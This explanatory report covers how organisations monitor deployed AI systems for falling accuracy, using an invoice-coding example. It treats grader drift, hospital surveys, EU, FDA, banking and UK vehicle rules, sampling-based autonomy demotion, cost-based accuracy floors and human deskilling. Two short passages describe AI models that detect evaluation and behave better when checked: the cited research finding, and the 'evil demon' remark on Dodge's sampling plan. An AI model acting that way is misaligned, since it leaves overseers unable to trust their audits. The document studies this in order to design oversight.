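The stricter grader makes an unchanged system appear to fall below its floor, while the lenient one hides a real fall of three points. If the grader and the system use the same underlying model, one update by the provider can change both. Even a fixed grader can mislead when the system's style changes, just as the automatic check in the programming test rejected correct code because of its new formatting.

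To help separate these causes, the company needs two sets of *fixed reference cases*. It already uses the stored validation invoices to test the system. To test the grader, the company has it mark stored outputs that accountants have already judged. The system doesn't run in that test, so any change in the marks comes from the grader. The validation study supplies 1,940 right codes for this test but only 60 wrong ones, so the company should add the mistakes that later audits find.

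Rerunning the same invoices is also more sensitive than comparing two different samples. Suppose that, after an update, 30 of the 2,000 stored invoices go from right to wrong and 10 go from wrong to right, so accuracy drops from 97% to 96%. McNemar's test, which is designed for paired results, considers only the invoices whose result changed:

z = (30 − 10) ÷ √(30 + 10) ≈ 3.2

This z is well above the usual threshold of 1.96. Two separate samples of 2,000 with the same scores would give a z of only 1.7. Random variation between runs doesn't bias the test, because when nothing has really changed, it produces about as many new mistakes as new successes.

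The company should keep some stored cases that the engineers never see, because tuning the prompt to known cases inflates the score. It should also send these cases through the same account, software and settings as real invoices. Anthropic's staff missed the deletion bug partly because their set-up differed from the public one.

A *pinned version* is a dated copy of a model that the provider promises not to alter. Pinning both the system and the grader removes one source of change until the versions expire. According to the critique of the ChatGPT study, OpenAI kept such copies for only a few months. Before a pinned grader expires, the company can run the old and new graders on the same outputs for a month to measure the difference between them. The company should test a new version of the system on the stored invoices before using it.

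Pinning the model would not have prevented the server faults of 2025, which affected how Anthropic ran the models. Pinning also doesn't keep the settings around a model constant. The company should set the reasoning effort explicitly instead of accepting a default, and store the full text of every request so that engineers can compare requests from before and after a decline. OpenAI's Codex team compared its requests this way and found two extra line breaks, which were harmless.

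*Periodic human regrading* covers cases missing from the stored sets, such as a new supplier's invoices. Each month, accountants judge a random sample of the graded outputs without seeing the grader's marks. The 200 invoices in the monthly audit can serve as this sample if the grader marks them too, and the company can use the audit results to correct the automated score, as prediction-powered monitoring does. The accountants' standards can also drift, so the company should occasionally include old cases in the sample and check whether their verdicts have changed.

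## Surveys of monitoring practice, and the rules that require it

Surveys are the main evidence of how many organisations use stored test cases, blind audits and human regrading. The most detailed survey covers hospitals in the United States.

### The survey behind the 58.1% figure

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after implementing it in 2024. The primary study is *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which analysed the American Hospital Association's survey of hospital information technology. A hospital's chief information officer usually answers that survey.

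The US health department's technology policy office, ASTP (2025), published a fuller breakdown of the same survey. Its 2024 figures cover 1,587 hospitals that use predictive AI, meaning software that classifies people or gives them risk scores.

| What the hospital did | For all or most models | For some or few | For at least one | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated accuracy | 71% | 11% | 82% | 15% |
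| Evaluated bias | 57% | 17% | 74% | 21% |
| Evaluated or monitored models after implementation | 58% | 20% | 79% | 18% |

The 58.1% is therefore the share of hospitals that monitored all or most of their models. About 79% monitored at least one, 18% did not know, and about 3% monitored none. A chief information officer who doesn't know whether anyone monitors the hospital's models would probably not hear about a decline in accuracy.

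Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals that evaluated accuracy for all or most models rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024. Over the same year, the share that were unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% to 16.8%. A hospital that doesn't know who developed its model can't ask the developer for the validation accuracy, so it has no baseline unless it ran its own study.

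The survey had separate questions on accuracy and monitoring. If 70.7% of hospitals evaluated accuracy and 58.1% monitored their models after implementation, between 28.8% (70.7 + 58.1 − 100) and 58.1% did both. A hospital that did both could have evaluated accuracy once, before launch, and then monitored only whether the software was running, so the share of hospitals that compared production accuracy with validation accuracy for most of their models could be anywhere from zero to 58%.

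The accuracy of Epic's sepsis model varied widely between hospitals, so it also matters whose patients a hospital uses for the evaluation. AHCJ's *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) describes an analysis of the 2023 survey, in which 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Many of those hospitals had not tested the models on their own patients before deploying them.

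Only 51% of hospitals responded to the 2024 survey. Non-respondents were more often small, rural and independent, so both analyses gave extra weight to respondents that resembled them. Weighting can't correct for hospitals that didn't respond because they had little monitoring to report. If half of the hospitals with predictive AI responded, and 58% of these monitored most of their models but only 40% of the others did, the true share would be 49%.

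Survey results can also appear to conflict because they use different denominators. Conteh and colleagues cite another survey in which 47.4% of hospitals did not assess accuracy, while ASTP found that 82% did. ASTP's figure covers only the 71% of hospitals that had predictive AI. If the other 29% were counted as not assessing accuracy, 42% of all hospitals in ASTP's data would fall into that group (1 − 0.71 × 0.82).

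Conteh and colleagues also cite Huang and colleagues for the claim that most of the hospitals that monitored their models lacked continuous drift detection. Huang and colleagues' results on model evaluation cover accuracy, bias and monitoring after implementation, but include no figure for drift detection. The claim may be true, but it needs better support.

### What respondents mean by monitoring

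In May and June 2026, the Center for Connected Medicine at UPMC and KLAS Research interviewed 27 leaders of US healthcare organisations. Among organisations that had deployed AI from outside suppliers, 92% said they evaluated it, according to TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers*. Some leaders used "validation" to mean making sure that a workflow functioned, while others meant assessing accuracy, bias and drift over time.

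Only 44% of the 27 leaders interviewed had a dedicated environment for testing AI. Even if they had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for that share would be about 26% to 65%. The interviews are more useful for showing that people understand the word differently than for estimating how common any practice is.

TechTarget's *How leaders can spot AI drift before it hurts the business* reports that 48% of organisations in a 2025 survey monitored their production systems for accuracy, drift and misuse. Pacific AI, which surveyed organisations in several industries, sells AI governance software, so it has a commercial interest in finding that many don't monitor. The figure also combines three activities, so an organisation that watches for employees entering confidential data but never checks the system's answers might or might not count itself as monitoring. The article gives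 neither the number of respondents nor the wording of the question.

The same article cites a Deloitte report in which 21% of organisations had mature governance for the risks of autonomous AI. That figure is specific to autonomous systems, but governance can consist of policies and committees without any measurement of accuracy.

Oversight appears much weaker in a review of published deployments than in the hospital survey. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), by a doctor who writes about medical AI, describes a review of 12 studies, none of which reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing. Yesil does not name the review, so readers can't check its criteria for choosing studies or its definition of a formal mechanism.

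Yesil concludes that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent", which overstates the finding. A study can leave out a mechanism that the hospital has, particularly if the study mainly examines how well the model predicts. A hospital's data team may also monitor accuracy without a formal role for clinicians. Even if the 12 studies were a random sample and reported everything, up to 22% of all deployments could have such a mechanism and there would still be at least a 5% chance that none of the 12 did. The review and the hospital survey can therefore both be right.

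A more informative survey would ask how many production cases someone checked last month, how they chose those cases, and what accuracy they found. The invoice company could answer that its accountants checked 200 random invoices and found 192 coded correctly. A company that monitors only response times and error messages would have to answer that it checked none.

### Six kinds of monitoring

A March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides monitoring into six categories, a vocabulary that could make such answers easier to compare. The last two columns apply these categories to the invoice company.

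| Category | What it measures | Example for the invoice system | Would it reveal more wrong codes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Monthly audit of 200 invoices | Yes |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Uptime and processing time | No, unless a fault causes both |
| Human factors | How people interact with the system, and the quality they experience | Accountants' complaints about codes | Sometimes, if someone notices them |
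| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Tests with forged invoices | Only errors that an attacker causes |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and policies | Check that the required logs exist | Only if a rule requires an accuracy check |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people and society | Effect on accounting jobs | No |

An organisation can do five of these carefully and still miss a fall in accuracy. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, but a survey with a separate question on each would at least distinguish accuracy audits from uptime dashboards.

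The NIST team began with 23 papers and drafted categories from them, partly by giving the abstracts to three language models. In April and May 2025 it held three online workshops: one for 33 federal experts, one for 26 invited outside experts, and one for 157 members of a NIST consortium. The report gives total attendance as over 250, but the three figures add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by topic, and the team revised its categories in response to their comments. It found the rest of its 87 papers by following citations and taking suggestions from participants.

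The team did not record the workshops, so the quotations in the report come from notes and chat messages. The number of statements on a topic measures how much attention it received, which may differ from how serious the problem is. For example, workshop participants spoke proportionately more about how people interact with AI, while the papers covered security more.

### Why a loss of accuracy is hard to notice

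Participants saw a need for performance baselines and for thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction. The invoice company has recorded both, but they are harder to set for open-ended work. An invoice has one correct code, while there are many acceptable ways to write to a supplier about a missing invoice number. Reviewers have to agree on what makes such a message wrong before their organisation can measure the accuracy of these messages.

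Frequent changes make comparison harder still. One participant asked how monitoring for drift should work when an organisation acts quickly on what it finds. If the invoice company edits the system's instructions every two weeks, each version codes about 5,000 invoices, of which the accountants audit about 100. That sample is large enough to detect a drop in accuracy to 92%, but far too small to detect the smaller drop to the accuracy floor. Pooling results across versions gives a larger sample but mixes good versions with bad ones. The company could instead make fewer, larger changes, or rerun its stored invoices after each edit.

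Rerunning stored cases may not show how a model behaves in real use. Rao and colleagues cite research in which models detected that they were being evaluated. A model might handle the stored invoices more carefully if their dates or format reveal the test. The random audit avoids this problem as long as the accountants draw the sample after the system has posted its codes.

Several obstacles to monitoring involve records. If an agent's tools run on different servers, engineers may have to assemble logs from each one to reconstruct a single task. Some performance problems appear only over long periods, so the organisation has to store records for longer and link them to later outcomes. Privacy rules and promises to customers can stop a supplier from sharing logs that a customer's auditors need. If staff use AI services through personal accounts, the organisation has no record of that use.

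User feedback is a poor substitute. A participant observed that most people ignore automatic pop-up surveys, or answer them only when unhappy. A rise in bad ratings could therefore mean that the system has got worse or that more unhappy users have answered.

Organisations also have reasons not to monitor their systems. Participants said that customers may be unwilling to pay for monitoring, that agents' long tasks are especially expensive to check, and that qualified staff are hard to find. Suppliers release new features faster than their customers can test them. Several of the papers and participants attributed weak oversight and a reluctance to share information to competitive pressure. Others said it was unclear what an organisation should do after detecting an anomaly, or who had the power to act. Some laws and official guidance now partly answer those questions.

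### The EU AI Act

The main monitoring duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to high-risk systems. These systems include software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products.

Article 15 requires such a system to have an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must state the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout the system's lifetime, to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act.

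Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor the system's operation on the basis of the instructions and to pass relevant information to the provider. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

Articles 15 and 72 of the EU AI Act together come close to requiring providers to compare a deployed system's accuracy with its validation accuracy. The provider has to publish an accuracy figure, keep performance consistent, and gather the data needed to check it. But the Act sets no tolerance, sample size or method. Suppose a provider states that its hiring software ranks applicants correctly in 90% of test cases, and a year later the figure is 85%. The provider has to judge whether 85% is still appropriate and whether performance has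 been consistent, and another provider could reach the opposite conclusion from the same numbers.

The deployer's duty is weaker because it depends on the instructions. If the instructions tell an employer only to watch for error messages, the employer can follow them without checking any rankings. The employer also doesn't have to suspend the software when accuracy drops, unless the drop creates one of the risks the Act covers. Unfair rejections could create such a risk, since they may affect applicants' fundamental rights.

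None of these duties applies yet. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows a manufacturer to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application for an AI device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will test each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application if they pass the tests.

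Suppose a company plans to retrain its X-ray software on images from new scanners, and promises to release the retrained version only if its sensitivity on a fixed test set is at least 95%. If it scores 93%, hospitals keep the old version. The plan compares new versions with a standard that was set at approval. But if the old version's sensitivity falls because hospitals have bought different scanners, this test doesn't apply, because the manufacturer hasn't changed the software. FDA guidance recommends that plans also describe monitoring in real use, but manufacturers don't have to submit a plan.

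In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in practice. It also asked which metrics and data sources are suitable, which signals should prompt a closer evaluation, and how to respond to a decline in performance. The request created no new duties. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports that a 2026 discussion paper on devices that use generative AI also covers monitoring after approval, and that the agency invited comments on it until 19 October.

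A good baseline may be missing in any case. The study described in that article examined 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only 12 of these trials had posted results. For most devices, a hospital would have to base its baseline on other evidence, such as tests on old records, which can overstate a device's accuracy on new patients.

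### Bank models in the United States

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. The agencies told banks to validate models before use and to keep monitoring them afterwards. Bank staff were to repeat many of the original development tests at regular intervals, compare the models' forecasts with actual outcomes, and review each model at least once a year.

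Suppose a model predicts that 4% of 5,000 loans, or 200, will default. If the model is right and defaults are independent, there is a 95% chance that the number will fall between about 173 and 227. If 260 borrowers default, the bank has to find out why. Borrowers often default together in a recession, so a realistic range would be wider. The guidance also treated a high rate of overrides by staff as a sign that a model might need revision.

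This comes closer than the EU and FDA rules to comparing production accuracy with validation accuracy, because the bank repeats the tests that supported the model's approval. The guidance also said that a bank's control staff should have the authority to restrict a model's use. But it described good practice and, like the EU Act, set no universal limit on how far performance may fall. Each bank had to choose its own thresholds and justify them to its supervisors.

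### Self-driving vehicles in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets a government minister, the Secretary of State for Transport, reduce a vehicle's autonomy. The minister can authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling it or watching the road. The minister must also arrange for monitoring of how authorised vehicles perform in general, and publish reports on the results.

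The minister can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, for example if a vehicle no longer meets the test for self-driving. A variation might restrict the vehicle to certain roads or weather conditions. This would be like sending only some suppliers' invoices back to an accountant. As of 2025, the government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

The safety principles under the Act must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This sets a minimum rather than a comparison with the results that led to a vehicle's authorisation. Suppose careful drivers have ten injury crashes per ten million miles, and a vehicle had four over the same distance in its trials. If the vehicle's rate later doubles to eight, it is still safer than the human drivers. A monitor that checked only the minimum would raise no alarm, although the doubling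 suggests that something has gone wrong.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | Who must monitor | What triggers action | Who can reduce autonomy | Comparison with accuracy at approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 15, 26 and 72 | The provider, and the deployer as the instructions direct | Failure to comply with the Act, a risk to health, safety or rights, or a serious incident | The provider, the deployer or a national authority | Implied by the duties to state accuracy and keep performance consistent; no set tolerance |
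| FDA change control plans | The manufacturer, as its plan describes | A planned change fails its tests | The manufacturer can withhold the change; the FDA can order a recall if a device is dangerous | Required for new versions only |
| SR 11-7, as issued in 2011 | The bank | Outcomes outside the expected range, or changes in products, customers or markets | The bank's control staff | Recommended, through repeated development tests |
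| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The Secretary of State | The vehicle no longer meets the self-driving test, or the company behind it fails its obligations | The Secretary of State | Not required; the standard is a careful and competent driver |

Neither the four rules nor Utah's agreement on prescription renewals sets a numerical fall in accuracy that automatically ends autonomous operation. A single number would be hard to write into law because a two-point fall means something different for a hiring tool, a scanner and a car. Regulators could require each organisation to state its own minimum accuracy, tolerance and sample size before approval, and then hold it to them. FDA change control plans already take this approach to new versions of a device.

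The rules also rely on parties with different incentives to act. A provider or manufacturer that finds a decline may lose sales by reporting it, and a bank's control staff may have to restrict a model that earns money for their employer. The British minister has no commercial interest in a vehicle but depends partly on data from the company behind it. An independent audit sample would help in each case, because the organisation that benefits from continued autonomy would no longer choose the evidence.

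None of the four rules covers the invoice company's system, because coding supplier invoices is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses and the system is not a medical device, a bank's risk model or a vehicle. So the company has to decide for itself who may take away the system's autonomy, and on what evidence.

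## Deciding on review, reduced autonomy or reinstatement

In 1943 Harold Dodge, a founder of statistical quality control, published a rule for when a factory can stop checking every item and when it has to start again. *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) describes the rule's two steps.

1. Check every item until i in a row are correct.
2. Then check only a random fraction f. At the first error, go back to step 1.

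For an AI system, step 1 is a placement in which a person approves every case, and step 2 is autonomy with a random audit. If p is the error rate, the long-run share of cases that people check is

f ÷ (f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)^i)

The table uses i = 100 and f = 5%, and assumes that the checkers correct every error they find.

| Error rate before checking | Share of cases checked | Error rate after corrections |
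|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 0.9% |
| 3% | 53% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.5% |

A system that makes more errors gets more checking, so the error rate after corrections never exceeds about 1.5%. The plan also reacts quickly. If the error rate jumped to 8% while the invoice company was sampling, its accountants would have a 90% chance of finding an error within about 575 invoices, which arrive in less than two days.

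Under Dodge's plan, the company's accountants would still check about 5,250 of the 10,000 invoices each month if the system were 97% accurate. They would also switch between full checking and sampling about 15 times a month, because a single error ends the sampling. A return to full checking is therefore not evidence that accuracy has fallen. The plan is meant to limit how many errors get through, not to test whether the system still performs as it did in validation.

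The formula depends on several assumptions, above all that reviewers catch every error. Suppose the system's error rate is 5% but the accountants notice only 60% of the errors they see. The error rate then appears to be 3%, so under the plan the accountants check 53% of invoices instead of 90%, and 3.4% of all invoices stay wrong instead of 0.5%. A company using such a plan has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch, for example with test cases containing known errors.

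Dodge also assumed that every item has the same chance of being wrong, independently of the others. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without this assumption, but a higher one. With i = 100 and f = 5%, the limit rises from 1.5% to 15.8%. The worst case occurs when every item is wrong during sampling and right during full checking. Hryniewicz reports that critics find this unrealistic because it would take an "evil demon" trying to outwit the inspector. This pattern would be less far-fetched for an AI system that could tell when people were checking everything.

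### Three current designs

Recent designs for AI systems make autonomy harder to gain than to lose. *The Digital Apprentice* sets the following conditions for moving a skill to a higher placement.

- The correction rate is lower than it was three review periods earlier.
- The correction rate is below a fixed limit.
- If the organisation has a validated way to score quality, enough of the outputs reach an acceptable score.
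- A person authorises the move, and the system records it.

Demotion happens automatically, without authorisation, when the correction rate passes a limit or when the system is too uncertain because its inputs look unfamiliar. To regain its placement, the skill must meet all the conditions again and get a new authorisation.

Requiring the correction rate to fall is a mistake for a system that is already good. If people corrected nothing three periods ago and correct nothing now, the rate hasn't fallen, so the system can't advance. A system with a steady 2% correction rate would pass only when chance made the latest period look better. A fixed limit on the correction rate, with a sample large enough to test it, is a better condition.

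*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, gives each agent a score from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, efficiency for 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each. Every agent starts with permission only to read and list data. Agents that score from 91 to 100 are in the top tier and get full access, with checks only after the fact.

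An average like this can hide poor accuracy. An agent with perfect marks on everything else could reach the 96 points AWS requires for promotion to the top tier with an accuracy score of only 84, and would keep that tier until its accuracy score dropped to 64. AWS prevents this for safety by giving safety a separate minimum, and describes the weights as a starting template. The invoice company should set a minimum for accuracy too.

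*Soei* requires a different kind of evidence before a coding agent may work with less supervision. It treats an agent's statement that a task is finished as an unverified claim and looks for an independent check, such as a test run, after the last change. One of its gates requires such a check for at least 95% of completed tasks before several agents may build on each other's work. In 45 recorded sessions by one developer, the share was 42%. The prototype records whether a check ran but not whether it passed, so reaching 95% wouldn't mean that 95% of the work was correct.

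None of the three publications reports a test of its rules for promotion and demotion. *Soei* leaves enforcing its gates to future work, and AWS gives no results. *The Digital Apprentice* describes a small pilot with 40 to 60 prompts in each arm, in which one language model wrote answers and another graded them. The average score fell from 0.957 to 0.930 when requests moved to a new topic, and it returned to 0.957 after the system switched to another way of generating answers. The pilot included no significance tests, and it examined how to repair quality, not whether the placement rules make good decisions.

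It still makes sense to treat promotion and demotion differently. A manager whose budget depends on automation may hesitate to demote a system, and an automatic rule demotes it without waiting for the manager to decide.

### A floor derived from costs

The accuracy floor should depend on what errors and reviews cost. Suppose it costs the invoice company $8 to review an invoice and $200 to deal with a wrong code, and 1% of reviewed invoices still have a wrong code. A reviewed invoice then costs $8 + 1% × $200 = $10 on average. An unreviewed invoice costs $200 times the system's error rate. Autonomy is therefore cheaper when

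system's error rate < error rate after review + (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error)

With these figures, the error limit is 1% + 8 ÷ 200 = 5%, which gives the company's accuracy floor of 95%. At 97% accuracy, an unreviewed invoice costs $6 on average, so autonomy saves $4 an invoice, or $40,000 a month before the cost of audits.

| Cost of a review | Cost of an error | Error rate after review | Accuracy floor |
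|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | $200 | 1% | 95% |
| $4 | $200 | 1% | 97% |
| $16 | $200 | 1% | 91% |
| $8 | $100 | 1% | 91% |
| $8 | $1,000 | 1% | 98.2% |
| $8 | $200 | 3% | 93% |

Cheaper reviews and costlier errors both raise the floor, so different kinds of invoice may need different floors. If a wrong code on capital equipment costs $1,000 because it distorts the tax accounts, the floor for equipment is 98.2%. The system codes only 88% of equipment invoices correctly, so it should never have handled them alone. An unreviewed equipment invoice costs $120 in errors on average, while a reviewed one costs $18.

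The formula uses a fixed error rate after review, but reviewers start from the system's suggestions, so they let more errors through when the system makes more. If accountants catch two-thirds of wrong codes, error rates of 3% and 9% fall to 1% and 3% after review. Autonomy is then cheaper than review up to an error rate of 8 ÷ (200 × ⅔) = 6%. By this calculation, the company's 95% accuracy floor is slightly cautious.

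Rare disasters are harder to include. If one wrong code in 10,000 leads to a loss of $1 million, it adds $100 to the average cost of an error and raises the floor from 95% to about 96.3%. At 500 errors a month, such a loss would occur about once every 20 months, which is too rare for the company to estimate its frequency from audits. The company should require human approval for actions that could cause such a loss, whatever the average accuracy.

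### Matching the response to the evidence

A company that can only leave its system alone or shut it down will tend to wait too long to act, because a shutdown is disruptive. The invoice company could take smaller steps instead.

| Evidence | Response | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A proxy signal changes | Investigate, and audit more invoices; the placement stays the same | An audit that finds no harmful drift |
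| Accuracy falls by more than the tolerance but stays above the floor | Find the cause, and keep the larger audit | A repair, or a decision to accept the lower accuracy |
| An audit confirms that one group of invoices is below its floor | An accountant approves every invoice in that group | Requalification for that group |
| An audit confirms that overall accuracy is below the floor | An accountant approves every invoice, or the company restores an earlier version that still passes | Requalification for the whole task |
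| A severe error occurs | Suspend the action immediately | An explanation of the error, a repair and requalification |

In this scheme, a score below the floor on a rerun of the stored validation invoices justifies reducing the system's autonomy. Proxy signals alone justify this only if errors are grave.

The company can act on a severe error without a statistical test. Suppose it believed the system had a one-in-a-million chance of paying a forged invoice, per invoice. It would expect such a payment in only about 1% of months, so a single case is strong evidence that the belief was wrong. AWS's design has an emergency stop for such situations, a single rule that denies every action by the agent, usually within seconds. A person on duty should be able to use it without asking the manager responsible for the system's savings.

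Demotion also has to limit what the system can instruct other systems to do. An invoice agent that loses permission to schedule payments can still get them scheduled if it can ask a payment agent to do it. AWS deals with this by giving a delegated action the lowest tier of any agent in the chain.

### Acting before proof

Statistical tests usually keep the chance of a false alarm low, often at 5%. That convention takes no account of what a mistake costs. Suppose the error rate is either 3%, as before, or 8%. If it is 8%, an unreviewed invoice costs $16 and demotion saves $6. If it is 3%, demotion wastes $4. Let q be the probability that the error rate is 8%. Demotion is cheaper on average when

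q × $6 > (1 − q) × $4

which means when q is above 40%. The company shouldn't wait until it is 95% sure.

The threshold is much lower if errors are serious. Suppose a system approves payments, a wrong payment costs $10,000, and the usual error rate is 0.05%. Review costs $8 a payment and leaves an error rate of 0.02%. Including expected losses from errors, autonomy normally costs $5 a payment and review costs $10, so a needless demotion wastes $5. If the error rate has risen to 1%, autonomy costs $100 and demotion saves $90. Demotion is worthwhile once the probability of such a rise reaches just over 5%.

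These thresholds can lead to opposite responses to the same alarm. In the earlier example of a drift detector on a system that rarely declines, 28% of alarms meant lost accuracy. If those declines were as large as the ones here, the invoice company should keep its system running and audit more invoices, while the payment company should suspend its system before investigating.

A quick audit makes waiting cheaper because the company loses money only until the result arrives. At an 8% error rate, three days of waiting cost the invoice company about $6,000 more than review would have. False alarms cause problems beyond the extra reviews. Accountants who repeatedly take over a system that turns out to be fine may stop taking alarms seriously, and a payment company that suspends its system every month may miss payment deadlines. If that happens, the company should improve the detector or suspend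 the system only for the riskiest payments.

### The invoice system from first warning to requalification

In the first week, the share of invoices that the system codes without a purchase order rises from 5% to 20%. This is a proxy signal, so the company investigates without changing the placement. The purchasing department explains that its new software enters orders about a week late. The company reruns its stored invoices and gets 97% accuracy again, so the system hasn't changed.

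In the second week, accountants audit a random sample of 300 invoices without an order and 200 with one. They find 36 errors (12%) in the first group and 6 (3%) in the second. Weighted by the groups' shares, the overall error rate is 0.20 × 12% + 0.80 × 3% = 4.8%. Overall accuracy is therefore 95.2%, still above the floor and within the two-point tolerance. But the 95% interval for the error rate on invoices without an order runs from about 9% to 16%, well above the 5% limit.

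The company therefore reduces the system's autonomy for invoices without an order. An accountant now approves these invoices, about 2,000 a month, and the system still posts the other 8,000 on its own. The change cuts the cost of each reviewed invoice from $24 to $10, which saves about $28,000 a month. Requiring approval for every invoice would have added $8 of unnecessary review to each of the other 8,000.

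The system has posted roughly 1,000 invoices without an order, and about 120 of them are wrong. Rechecking all 1,000 costs $8,000 and could prevent up to $24,000 in damage, so the accountants recheck them. Factory inspectors have used the same idea. Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, changed what Dodge's plan does after an error. In one of their versions, inspectors check the whole segment of production that contained the error.

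Engineers then change the system so that it holds an invoice until the order arrives. Before restoring autonomy, the company validates the system again, a step called *requalification*. This has to use new invoices from the affected group, because nearly all the stored ones had an order from the start. The accountants code a random sample of the new invoices without seeing the system's answers. Their approvals during the demotion aren't enough, because they could see the answers they were approving.

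The system now passes only if there is evidence that its accuracy is above the floor. A workable rule is to check a sample of 630 invoices, less than two weeks' supply from this group, and pass the system if it made at most 22 errors. Under this rule, a system with 95% accuracy would pass less than 5% of the time, and one with 97% accuracy would pass about 80% of the time.

Suppose the accountants find 17 errors. The finance director signs the new authorisation, and the company adds the result and the new system version to its record. For the next two months the accountants audit 20% of this group, about 400 invoices a month, in case the repair works less well at the end of a quarter or with new suppliers.

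If the system had failed, the company could not simply have tried again with another sample, because a system at the 95% floor has about a 21% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The company should allow a new attempt only after it has found and repaired a cause, and should record the failures as well as the pass.

Dodge's plan has this weakness in an extreme form, because it lets a system keep trying until it gets 100 cases in a row right. A system with a 5% error rate will do so after about 3,400 checked invoices on average, which takes about ten days. Hryniewicz describes a stricter version by Belyaev in which every error adds i cases to the number still to check. With i = 100, a system with an error rate above 1% will eventually enter full checking and never leave it.

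### Whether people can take the work back

Reducing the system's autonomy protects the company only if it has enough accountants to review the invoices. At $48 an hour, an $8 review takes ten minutes, so reviewing all 10,000 invoices would take about 1,670 hours a month, the work of more than ten full-time accountants. If the company kept three accountants after automating the task, they could review at most 2,900 invoices a month. That would be enough if the system lost autonomy over one group of invoices, but not if it lost autonomy over all of them.

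The company needs a plan for the remaining invoices before it grants the system autonomy. It could hold invoices that aren't due soon, send the most costly kinds to the accountants first, or hire temporary staff who already know the coding manual. If an earlier version of the system still passes when tested on current invoices, restoring it may require no extra staff.

Software teams provide some indirect evidence that review can become a bottleneck. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) cites a Faros AI report on more than 10,000 developers, in which adoption of AI tools was associated with 98% more accepted code changes and a 91% increase in review time. These teams were reviewing extra work rather than taking work back from a system, but the same people would have to do both.

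People may also have lost practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths. The system was on or off depending on the date, so the researchers could examine how the doctors performed without it in the same months that they were using it.

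Before the centres introduced the system, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of 648 examinations without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the study doesn't show that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths.

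The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that a general trend, the season or a change in patients could explain the fall, since each period lasted only three months. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

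van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, offer another interpretation. Doctors may put less effort into a task that a tool does reliably and more into others, which is harmful only if they can no longer manage when the tool fails. The letter recommends regular practice with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. In a published reply, Budzyń and two colleagues describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

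A later trial in Norway found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
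|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, however, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss. It also measured something different from the Polish study, which tested doctors while they were still using AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. That would somewhat reassure a company planning a long demotion, but its reviewers would still be least prepared in the first days.

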